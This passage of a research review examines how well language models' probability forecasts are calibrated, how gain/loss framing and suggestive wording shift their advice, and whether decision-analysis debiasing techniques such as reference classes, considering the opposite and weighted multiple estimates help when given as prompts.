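The difficulty of the questions could explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to some events and 20% to others, and makes 100 forecasts of each kind on easy questions and another 100 of each on hard ones. The table shows how often the events happen:

| Forecast | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
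| 20% | 5% | 35% | 20% |

The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is too cautious on easy questions and too extreme on hard ones. This is the hard-easy effect applied to events. If a test had three easy questions for every hard one, events it gave an 80% chance would happen 87.5% of the time, and researchers would report hedging. With three hard questions for every easy one, those events would happen 72.5% of the time, and researchers would report overconfidence.

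The two main studies fit this pattern. Alur and colleagues call ForecastBench relatively easy, and their system's Brier score on it was 0.108. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on KalshiBench, barely better than the 0.24 expected from giving every event a 40% chance.

KalshiBench may have been harder partly because the models had no news. Without news, a forecaster should stay closer to the usual frequency of similar events, and Claude apparently didn't stay close enough. A forecaster with useful news can make more extreme forecasts, and will appear too cautious if it doesn't. To separate the effect of news from that of difficulty, researchers would need to give one model the same questions with and without news and compare its calibration curves. Alur and colleagues compared accuracy this way and found that search improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, but that improvement doesn't show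 how the calibration curve changed.

If a model tends to overrate "yes", the share of events that happen also affects whether its forecasts look too cautious or too extreme. Suppose its forecasts are always 10 points too high. Events it gives 20% will happen 10% of the time, which looks like hedging, while events it gives 80% will happen 70% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. In the spring 2026 FutureEval season, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved "no", so a model with this bias would probably make more low forecasts than high ones and appear to hedge overall. This effect explains little of Claude's result on KalshiBench, where its average forecast was about 44% and 40% of the events happened.

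Averaging several forecasts can turn overconfidence into hedging. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but a model's answer varies randomly between 55% and 85%. When it forecasts 85%, the event happens only 70% of the time, so its single forecasts are too extreme. The average of many runs is the correct 70%.

The average can be too cautious when the runs find different evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance and two runs each find an independent piece of news that would justify raising it to 70%. Their average is 70%. Someone who had read both pieces would multiply the odds, (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, and forecast about 84%.

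The AIA system combined forecasts from agents that searched independently and could find different articles, while KalshiBench used single forecasts. Combining forecasts could also explain why the superforecasters' median, taken from about eight people per question, was too cautious. In the football study, the seven models' probabilities were so similar, with an average correlation of 0.943, that averaging them would have had little effect. A correction that improves combined forecasts by moving them away from 50% could therefore make a model's single forecasts worse.

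## Does equivalent wording change a model's advice?

Many language models give different advice when the same facts are worded differently. The answer usually shifts between firm and uncertain, and seldom from yes to no. Some of this could be reasonable, because a person's wording can reveal what they know or fear, and few of the experiments rule that out.

### The same probability as a gain or a loss

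Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one of them, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The user describes the chances in one of three ways and asks what to do:

| Wording | How the user describes the chances |
|---|---|
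| Neutral | An estimated 60% probability of a positive outcome |
| Gain | A 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome |
| Loss | A 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome |

All three wordings give the same probability. The neutral wording, like the gain wording, mentions only the good outcome, so the main comparison is between gain and loss.

Each decision appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, giving 2,880 prompts in total. The models answered each prompt in a separate conversation with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5. This produced 6,644 complete sets, each containing one model's valid answers to all three wordings.

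The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of the sets. Only 42 sets (0.6%) reversed between "yes" and "no", and the other 98.1% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". In 92% of the changes, the loss wording made the advice one step more cautious, moving it from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 sets) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 sets). It also raised the rated risk by 0.285 points on average. Three people who compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing the wording also judged that the loss answers presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

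Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three of the models on 32 of the scenarios, rewritten in a more conversational style. Repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to the gain and loss prompts.

The models may have been reacting partly to the size of the number in each prompt, as they do with anchors. When the chance of success is 20%, the gain prompt contains "20%" and the loss prompt contains "80%". When it is 80%, the numbers are reversed. The loss wording raised the rated risk by 0.535 points at a 20% chance of success but only 0.109 at 80%, and it raised the models' stated confidence by 0.79 points at 20% but lowered it by 0.14 at 80%. The four probabilities are symmetrical around 50%, so any such effect should roughly cancel out in the overall averages. A 50% condition,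 in which both prompts would contain the same number, would have been a cleaner test.

### A safe option or a gamble

In the Asian disease problem, respondents choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios of this kind, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each scenario, 600 units were at risk and the safe option kept 200 of them. They wrote every scenario in both gain and loss wording.

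They also tested whether more information would reduce the effect. Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven cards about the options, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The model chose the cards by name and then read them. The table gives the framing gap, which is the percentage of safe choices with gain wording minus the percentage with loss wording:

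| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the gap was 50 points. Without cards, four of the six models had larger gaps, though the scenarios differed from those in the original experiment.

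Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as within 10 points only if its entire 95% interval was within 10 points. Two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met this standard, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. In six others, the measured gap was below 10 points but the interval extended past 10. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points.

Even the smaller gaps don't show that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time with gain wording, so a push toward safety could only raise the number of safe choices with loss wording, which narrows the gap. The prompt also had a different format when there were no cards, which may explain part of the drop in the gap between zero and two cards. Despite the push toward safety, GPT-4o-mini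 chose the safe option less often with loss wording as it saw more cards, falling from 60% of the time after two cards to 34% after four.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario. When the safe option was worded as 400 people dying for certain, GPT-4.1 chose it in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%. In every other version of the scenarios, both models chose the safe option in at least 96.7% of runs. The models have probably seen the closely similar Asian disease problem in training, which could explain the difference, but the mention of deaths could also explain it.

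Paraphrasing the original scenarios also changed the results, even though the numbers and the gain or loss wording stayed the same. Without cards, a model's gap differed between the original and paraphrased versions by 7 to 50 points, so a test that uses one scenario in one wording is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. The study also doesn't allow a fair comparison with people, because its 198 student participants saw each topic in only one wording, always with the gain scenarios first.

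### Do reasoning models resist framing?

Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, partly because an earlier study had found them largely insensitive to framing. That study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), compared 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff, whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Ordinary chat models were much less consistent.

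In one question in this experiment, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. In the "loss" version, it chooses between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. These are different situations that nobody needs to treat alike, so the experiment doesn't test equivalent wording.

The scoring makes the result even harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it prefers one option when the amounts are gains and the other when they are losses. A model that maximises expected payoff counts as consistent, because it would gamble for the gain (0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000, which is more than 3,500) and accept the certain loss. So does a person who takes the certain gain and gambles to avoid the loss, as people usually do. Someone who prefers certainty both times counts as inconsistent, although there is nothing wrong with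 that preference. This may be why people came out as less sensitive to framing than the chat models, which surprised the researchers.

The same study's test of option order is better evidence. Swapping the two options changes nothing that matters to the decision, but it strongly affected the chat models' choices and hardly affected the reasoning models'. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of this difference.

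If reasoning models resist framing by calculating expected payoffs, they may lose this protection when the expected payoffs are equal. In the Asian disease problem, both programs save 200 people on average, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. The startup question also poses a problem because it gives the probability of a good outcome but not its size, so models can't calculate an expected payoff.

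Zhang and colleagues' results fit this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues class as a reasoning model, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of sets, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4%. The other models' rates ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. With the conversational prompts, Gemini's rate was 14.1%, the lowest of the three models tested. Reasoning may reduce the effect of wording on advice, but it doesn't eliminate it. None of these studies gave reasoning models a choice between a safe option and a gamble in two equivalent wordings.

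### Questions that suggest an answer

Users often put their own guess into a question. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) studied this with cases from law, medicine and finance that had known right answers, mostly based on expert judgment. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain in small claims court, but the local branch has closed, and they ask whom to name in the claim. The model has to identify the area of law the question belongs to. The right answer is "courts", but the wording can suggest "consumer" instead.

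Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions. They got 55% to 62% right when the wording was neutral, 67% to 90% when the question named the right answer, and 28% to 61% when it named a wrong one. In every model family, larger models resisted wrong suggestions better. When the question named a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 scored 34% with 8 billion parameters and 61% with 70 billion.

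Some questions also contained a misleading premise, such as a reminder that the customer was unhappy with the shop. When these questions also named a wrong answer, the models scored 35% to 59%, about the same as without the premise. On otherwise neutral questions, they scored 67% to 85%, which is higher than their scores on neutral questions with no premise. Adding a premise must therefore have made the task easier in some way, so the comparison can't measure the harm done by a false presupposition.

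The multiple-choice results are better evidence that suggestions affect answers than the most dramatic result, which is that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. Each case had at least 54 of these versions, so a model that got 99% of them right, with errors scattered at random, would get every version right in at most about 58% of cases (0.99⁵⁴). Half of the versions were negative, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", which makes it easy to mix up yes and no. Some versions also seem to change the question. For example, one asks whether the small claims case is a courts question "based on" the customer's dissatisfaction. Kim and colleagues count "no" as the right answer, although the case is a courts question.

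### Status quo, defaults and advisers

People tend to prefer an option if it is already in place or selected in advance. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models do the same. Jhang points out that the prompts in those studies often combined the label "current" or "default" with a hint that somebody recommended the option.

To separate these, Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions between two options, about matters such as software settings and subscriptions. Models gave the probability that one of the options was better for the person described. In some versions that option was the status quo, in others a prefilled default, and the prompt stated that the assignment was random and that switching cost nothing. In a third kind of version, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended the option. The table shows how many percentage points higher the probability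 was when the label or recommendation was attached to that option instead of the other one:

| Model | Random status quo | Random default | Adviser's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 53.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 | 1.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.3 | 0.1 | 64.0 |

The random labels had almost no effect on the two strongest models. The estimates for the two open models are also small, but less certain. The interval for Qwen3-8B's response to a default runs from about −9 to 8 points, so a moderate bias remains possible.

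The much larger response to the adviser may be sensible. If two options seem equally good and an adviser picks the better one 75% of the time, the recommended option should get 75% and the other 25%, a difference of 50 points. Most of the models therefore acted as if the adviser were right about three times in four. That is plausible for someone who has studied the case, though the experiment can't show that it is correct.

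These judgments were about what would be better for somebody else, and a model acting for a user might treat a default differently. Real defaults are also seldom chosen at random. An employer may make a pension plan the default because it suits most employees, while a shop may preselect insurance because it is profitable.

### When wording carries information

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something from the phrase. Similarly, a user who mentions the 40% chance that an investment won't pay off may be more worried about losing the money than one who mentions the 60% chance that it will. An adviser who recommended more caution for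 this reason would not be making a mistake.

How much the wording should matter depends on how closely it is linked to something relevant, such as whether the user can afford to lose the money. Suppose half of all users can't, and 60% of those users would choose the loss wording, compared with 40% of the others. A user who chooses the loss wording then has a 60% chance of being unable to afford the loss, compared with 40% for a user who chooses the gain wording. This difference should change the advice only in fairly close cases. It would be hard to justify GPT-4o-mini's rate of 63% this way, but nobody has measured how strong the link is.

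The argument also assumes that the words are the user's own. Many people repeat figures from a brochure or a salesperson, and sellers have a reason to mention the chance of success. A model that took this into account would be more cautious after the gain wording, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite.

Their experiment doesn't rule out the objection, because the prompts don't explain why the user mentioned one outcome and not the other. In a further test, they stated both probabilities in every prompt, and the share of changed recommendations fell to 6.7%. But this made the gain and loss prompts identical, so the remaining changes came from variation between runs. The test shows how to make advice more consistent, but not that the earlier differences were errors.

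The same objection applies to the choice between a safe option and a gamble, and there the two wordings may not even be fully equivalent. Chandramouli and Gernand note that the gain version of the outbreak problem states only that 200 people are saved, while the loss version states that 400 die. A reader could take the gain version to mean that at least 200 survive. The cards described both what each option would keep and what it would lose, which should have made this misreading less likely for models that opened the relevant cards, but they did not explain the original choice of words.

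The *Framing QA* cases rule out part of the objection, because a model that knows the right answer has no reason to abandon it when the user suggests another. If the model is unsure, it might reasonably give the user's guess some weight. The guesses in this benchmark were worthless, since the multiple-choice questions named each of the three wrong answers as often as the right one, but the models had no way of knowing that.

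Two of Jhang's experiments rule out this explanation. In the test with random labels, the prompt states that the label carries no information. The other experiment is an arithmetic problem. The prompt gives either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups that make up 60% and 40% of a population, and always asks for the overall success rate. If the groups succeed 50% and 40% of the time, the answer is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46%, whatever the speaker's reasons for mentioning failures.

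When four models without a reasoning mode replied directly, their answers differed by 9.2 points on average between the two wordings. The difference disappeared when the prompt told them to work through the arithmetic first. This suggests that the difference came from calculation mistakes rather than a reaction to the idea of failure.

The strongest models showed almost no effect when the prompt said the wording was uninformative. The large effects come from experiments where models could reasonably have treated the wording as informative. That doesn't prove that those effects are reasonable, because a random label is less likely to sway a model than a choice between saving lives and letting people die. None of these studies included a direct test, which would repeat the gain and loss prompts with an added sentence saying that a coin toss had decided which probability to mention.

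## Do debiasing procedures from decision analysis work as prompts?

Most debiasing techniques that help people have had little effect as prompts, and a few made models less accurate. But telling a model to work through the arithmetic removes most errors on problems with a calculable answer, and telling it to rewrite the question first can remove a misleading sentence. Neither result comes from forecasts of real events.

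### How an analyst interviews an expert

Decision analysts get probabilities from experts through a structured interview, because just asking for a number invites anchoring and overconfidence. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, described the interview their group at the Stanford Research Institute used. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, explained the method for other interviewers. The interview's five phases are motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying.

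Suppose a company needs a sales manager's forecast for a new product. In the motivating phase, the analyst explains what the forecast is for and looks for reasons the manager might have to distort it, such as a bonus for beating it. In the structuring phase, the analyst makes sure the question has only one meaning. The manual's test is whether a clairvoyant could answer with one number without asking what the question meant. "Sales of the new product" fails because it could mean orders or deliveries, in units or in dollars. In the conditioning phase, the analyst finds out what the manager is basing the forecast on and brings up evidence the manager may have overlooked, such as the record of earlier launches. The analyst also checks whether last year's sales plan is acting as an anchor.

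The analyst collects the probabilities only after this, in a step called encoding. One tool is a wheel with two coloured sectors, one of them orange. The manager chooses between betting that sales will exceed 10,000 units and betting that a spinning pointer will stop on orange. The analyst changes the size of the orange sector until both bets look equally good. If orange then covers 30% of the wheel, the manager's probability is 30%. To verify the result, the analyst plots the answers as a curve and checks whether the manager would bet on what it implies.

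In encoding, the analyst first asks for the highest and lowest sales the manager considers possible, then asks how sales could fall outside that range, and leaves the central value for later. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) explain why the order matters. People who start from a best guess of 10,000 adjust too little from it when setting their high and low values, perhaps stopping at 9,000 and 11,000. The best guess acts as an anchor and makes the range too narrow, an error called overprecision. A manager who starts by describing how a rival's launch could cut sales to 4,000 has no central number to anchor on.

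Staël von Holstein and Matheson based their methods on both years of practice and experiments, and Kahneman and Tversky advised their group. That experience was not a controlled test of the whole interview, and the best evidence concerns individual remedies.

### What helps people

Warnings are the easiest remedy for anchoring to apply and probably the weakest. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) found in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that an irrelevant number still influenced the answers of people who had been told in advance that it could.

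Considering the opposite works better. If an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that fit it, the remedy is to look for facts that don't. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) had car experts value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. The price had much less influence on experts who first had to give reasons against it. Herzog and Hertwig asked people how their answer to a factual question might be wrong, then had them answer again. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reports that combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as combining two answers without this step.

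Using a reference class means starting from how often similar events have happened, then adjusting for the details of the case, which people tend to rely on too much. Much of the evidence in people comes from forecasting training that also included other advice. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, gave volunteers in a forecasting tournament less than an hour of training, some of it on reference classes. Over four years, the trained groups' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters'. The trial didn't separate the effects of the different parts of the training.

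*A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a method in which people give a probability for each of a set of intervals covering all possible values, with the total adding up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster of tomorrow's temperature gives 3% to anything below 10°C, 12% to 10–15°C, 40% to 15–20°C, 30% to 20–25°C, 10% to 25–30°C and 5% to anything higher. A 90% range leaves out 5% at each end. The bottom 5% consists of the 3% below 10°C plus a sixth of the next interval, so the range runs from about 10.8°C to 30°C. Ranges calculated this way contained the truth more often than 90% ranges that people stated directly. The method makes people consider values they would otherwise have ignored.

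### Warnings and instructions to ignore

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried many of these remedies on forecasts. They gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench about events after the models' training data ended. The basic prompt simply asked for a probability. The researchers compared it with 37 variations, most of which added an instruction or two. The table shows how some of these changed the Brier score, with negative numbers meaning better forecasts:

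| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 | −0.005 |
| Imagine that the forecast failed, and explain why | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Start from the frequency of similar events | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 | −0.019 |
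| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The main analysis accounts for repeated use of the same questions and models. The simpler analysis treats every forecast as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

Neither warning had a detectable effect on accuracy. The overconfidence warning also didn't make the models more cautious. Their forecasts averaged 13.7 percentage points from 50% with the warning and 13.4 points without it. The result for the other warning is weak evidence about anchoring, because the researchers planted no anchors in the questions and measured only accuracy. OptimismBench's test of a warning about optimism was also inconclusive.

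Appeals to motivation did no better. Offering the models a tip, describing high personal stakes or mentioning the scoring rule raised the Brier score by 0.004 to 0.006, and none of the increases was significant. Paying Tversky and Kahneman's subjects for accuracy hadn't reduced anchoring either.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, an older experiment by Lou and Sun, tested whether instructions reduce the effect of actual anchors. It used 12 questions with hints from named forecasters, such as "Tom" predicting a temperature of 60°F in Ottawa and "Sally" predicting 76°F. Lou and Sun told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore the hint, to reason step by step, to state general principles first, or to reflect on their answers. None of these instructions clearly helped. We calculate from their published averages that the mean anchoring index was 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for GPT-4o without any remedy,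 and 0.89 and 0.88 with the instruction to ignore the hint.

That instruction described the hint as "an answer from a PTF expert" (PTF is a prediction game), which may have made the hint more persuasive. The anchors were informative, so giving them some weight was not a mistake in itself, although the models did not follow an explicit request.

Showing GPT-4 both hints at once seemed to work when they were on either side of the answer it gave without them. In the Ottawa example, it answered 68.5°F with both forecasts and 68°F with neither. But 68°F is also the midpoint of the two forecasts, 60°F and 76°F, so a model that averaged them would do just as well. On the other four questions, the answer moved well away from the original one. On one, GPT-4 answered 6 without the hints and 10 with both.

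Newer models do respond to an instruction to ignore information, but not always by the right amount. Jhang described everyday situations and asked for the probability of an outcome. In other conversations, he revealed that the outcome had happened, told the model to ignore it, and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone. People usually overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash did the opposite, giving the outcome a lower probability than when they hadn't known about it. Leaving out the instruction raised Sonnet 5.5's estimate by 3.9 points, so the instruction did have an effect. The models may have overcorrected, though the question was also worded differently when the outcome was revealed.

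### Finding and rewriting the misleading part

Researchers can have a model look for the part of a prompt that causes bias, instead of just warning it about bias. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, with a method they call self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. The model checks the prompt sentence by sentence for bias, names the type of bias, and rewrites the prompt. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to correct, then answers the rewritten prompt.

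They tested it on two-option questions about finance, medicine and law, after adding sentences that favoured the wrong option, such as one stating that most people chose it. Averaged over four models and the three fields, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points when the prompt included a warning about bias, by 24 when the model rewrote the prompt in one step, and by 37 with the full method. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, gained almost as much from the one-step rewrite as from the full method, except when a prompt contained several misleading sentences.

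A warning can therefore help when it applies to a specific sentence. Rewriting probably works better because it removes the sentence before the model answers.

However, every added sentence pointed to the wrong answer, so a method that deleted all hints would score very well, even if it would also delete useful ones. One sentence stated that 70% of the questions had a certain answer. Lyu and colleagues treat this as availability bias, the tendency to judge events by how easily examples come to mind. But a forecaster who starts from a reference class is supposed to use this kind of information. The figure was false, but the models couldn't check it. Another sentence threatened severe punishment for a mistaken choice of one option, which was in fact correct, and none for a mistaken choice of the other. If the threat were real, a person who wasn't sure might sensibly choose the option that carried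 no punishment. The experiment didn't test anchoring or overconfidence.

### Considering the opposite

Hills suggests a very simple version of this remedy, following a model's answer with the question "Could you be wrong?" He demonstrates it with three examples from ChatGPT-4o. In one, he asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that having more options makes choosing harder. The model first explained the effect and gave supporting evidence. It mentioned the controversy about that evidence only after the follow-up question. The controversy includes an analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero. In another example, the model answered a question about an invented disease as if the disease were real, then acknowledged that it seemed to be fictional.

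Hills repeated each example more than ten times with similar results, but he didn't measure accuracy, and the first answer in all three examples had something wrong with it. The examples therefore don't show how the question affects good answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the question makes it abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. At this starting accuracy, the question helps only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Abandoning right answers is a real concern, because in the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations when a patient merely expressed doubt.

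Herzog and Hertwig's subjects had some protection against this because the experimenters combined both answers. It is safer to ask a model "Could you be wrong?" to find objections for a person to consider than to have it replace its answer.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured how such prompts affected forecasting accuracy. Asking a model to imagine that its forecast had failed and asking it to list pros and cons each improved the Brier score by a little under 0.01 in the main analysis. Telling it to critique itself improved the score by 0.004. None of these differences was statistically significant.

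For framing, the natural equivalent is to consider the opposite wording. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tests a procedure in which a model answers a question, rewords it in the opposite frame, writes itself a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model per question. The paper tests the procedure mainly on eight small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), using questions about social stereotypes, such as whether men are more rational or women more emotional. On BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes, the gap in measured bias between positive and negative wordings fell by 92% on average.

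Most of this improvement may come from having the model revise its answer rather than from having it consider the opposite frame. The researchers added the steps one at a time for Llama-3.1-8B and published results for three kinds of stereotype. The average gap fell from 7.4 points to 2.7 when the model only revised its answer, to 2.3 when it also wrote a guideline, and to 1.2 when it also reworded the question. Revision alone therefore accounted for about three quarters of the reduction.

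BBQ also makes consistency easy. The scenes don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is always "unknown", and a model that always gave this answer would have no gap. The question of whether to invest in a friend's startup has no such answer. Lim and colleagues also reduced the gap on yes-or-no decisions about people, which are closer to advice, but there they measured discrimination between groups, not whether each recommendation stayed the same.

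### Reference classes and forecasting advice

Two of the best results in the forecasting trial came from prompts based on reference classes. Asking how often similar events happen improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, and asking about 100 similar cases improved it by 0.014 to 0.019, depending on the analysis. The models' scores averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so these gains are roughly 5% to 9%, a proportional improvement similar to that from training people.

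The evidence for these two prompts is much weaker, though. Both had significant effects only in the simpler analysis. In the main analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues seem to have corrected their p-values twice for the number of prompts they tested, which makes the results look weaker than they are. With a single correction, the p-values are about 0.13 for the 100-cases prompt and 0.25 for the other, still not significant. A follow-up on the same questions, with two early reasoning models added, combined the two instructions and found an improvement of only 0.004 in the main analysis. The researchers had picked the most successful of 37 prompts, and some of those had probably done well by luck.

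Models may also need little help with base rates when a prompt states them. Jhang gave models problems like this one: 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The probability that someone with a positive result has the condition is (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%. People often neglect the 1% and give a much higher figure. The models were so accurate that Jhang dropped the formal tests of this bias. In a real forecast, the harder part is deciding which past cases are similar and finding out how often the event occurred in them.

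The instruction to reason in a Bayesian way was one of the two that clearly made forecasts worse, by 0.025 to 0.030. The forecasts became more extreme, averaging 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the basic prompt. Bayesian reasoning updates probabilities on new evidence, but the models had no news to update on, so they may have invented evidence and then given it too much weight. More extreme forecasts aren't always worse. Step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts to 17.2 points from 50%, and their accuracy was, if anything, slightly better.

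Jhang found a similar problem when he put the information into a story and told models to write down a starting probability, the change due to the evidence, and a final estimate. The average error rose from 15.7 to 25.4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and from 11.1 to 15.4 for Gemma 4. Qwen3-8B also did slightly worse, while Nemotron 3.5, a larger model, improved from 24.1 to 16.7. The fixed steps may have led weaker models to add quantities that shouldn't be added. These results were exploratory and came from eight problems. In a later test where four models could calculate the answer, a general instruction to work through the arithmetic reduced the average error from 5.1 to 0.8 points.

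Forecasting advice in a prompt is a poor substitute for training people. Telling models to act as superforecasters changed the Brier score by only 0.001 or 0.002 in the main analyses, whether the description was short or long. One prompt written by superforecasters made the score 0.023 worse. It told the model to think of related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each was true, and combine the results. Models may gain little from a summary of forecasting advice if their training data already included many books on the subject.

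### Asking for five estimates

Jhang's main experiment tested a procedure in which the model gives five estimates and weights each by how likely it thinks that estimate is. The weights add up to 1, and a program calculates the weighted average. The procedure resembles two of the human remedies. Considering the opposite also makes the judge produce more than one answer, and Haran and colleagues' method also asks for weights across several possibilities.

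In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen hiker who records birds both drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%. When prompted for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%, practically the same as the direct answer.

Jhang preregistered 45 tests for five configurations and set the smallest effect he would consider important, such as 0.10 on the anchoring index or 5 points on most probability measures. After he allowed for missing answers, 11 tests showed an effect in a clear direction. At least six of those compared different kinds of direct answer and so did not test the five-estimate format. Only one of the 11 effects was clearly larger than the smallest he considered important, and in that test the five-estimate format did harm.

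That result came from gpt-oss-120b. The prompt stated that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 points, perhaps because the request suggests that the answer is uncertain. The same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

The effect on anchoring also depended on the model. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These are averages, not formal tests, but they suggest that the format mainly helps models that would otherwise copy the anchor.

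A later experiment separated the effect of asking for several estimates from that of asking for weights. It gave four models the arithmetic problems about success and failure rates, as well as problems about updating a probability. The table gives average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how far apart the answers to the two wordings were:

| Prompt | Error on probability updates | Error on reworded questions | Gap between wordings |
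|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Work through the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights increased the three errors by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the weighted answers again with equal weights, the errors changed by less than 0.07 points. The request must therefore have changed the estimates themselves, rather than adding error through badly chosen weights. He didn't establish how, but the extra task may have interfered with the calculation.

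Asking models for several weighted estimates instead of a direct answer made their probability updates worse but their answers to reworded questions better. The improvement came largely from Gemma 4, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Depending on which model Jhang left out, the average for the other three could even be slightly worse than with direct answers. Working through the arithmetic was better than both direct answers and weighted estimates on every measure.

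The order of the estimates made no detectable difference. In a small pilot, GPT-4o mini was more accurate when it gave a single best estimate before the other five, though decision analysts recommend the opposite order. Jhang then registered a larger test with four models. Giving the best estimate first changed the average error on probability updates by −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 1.4, and listing the estimates in ascending order didn't clearly help either. Jhang measured the accuracy of an average, not whether ranges were wide enough, so the study doesn't directly test asking for extremes first.

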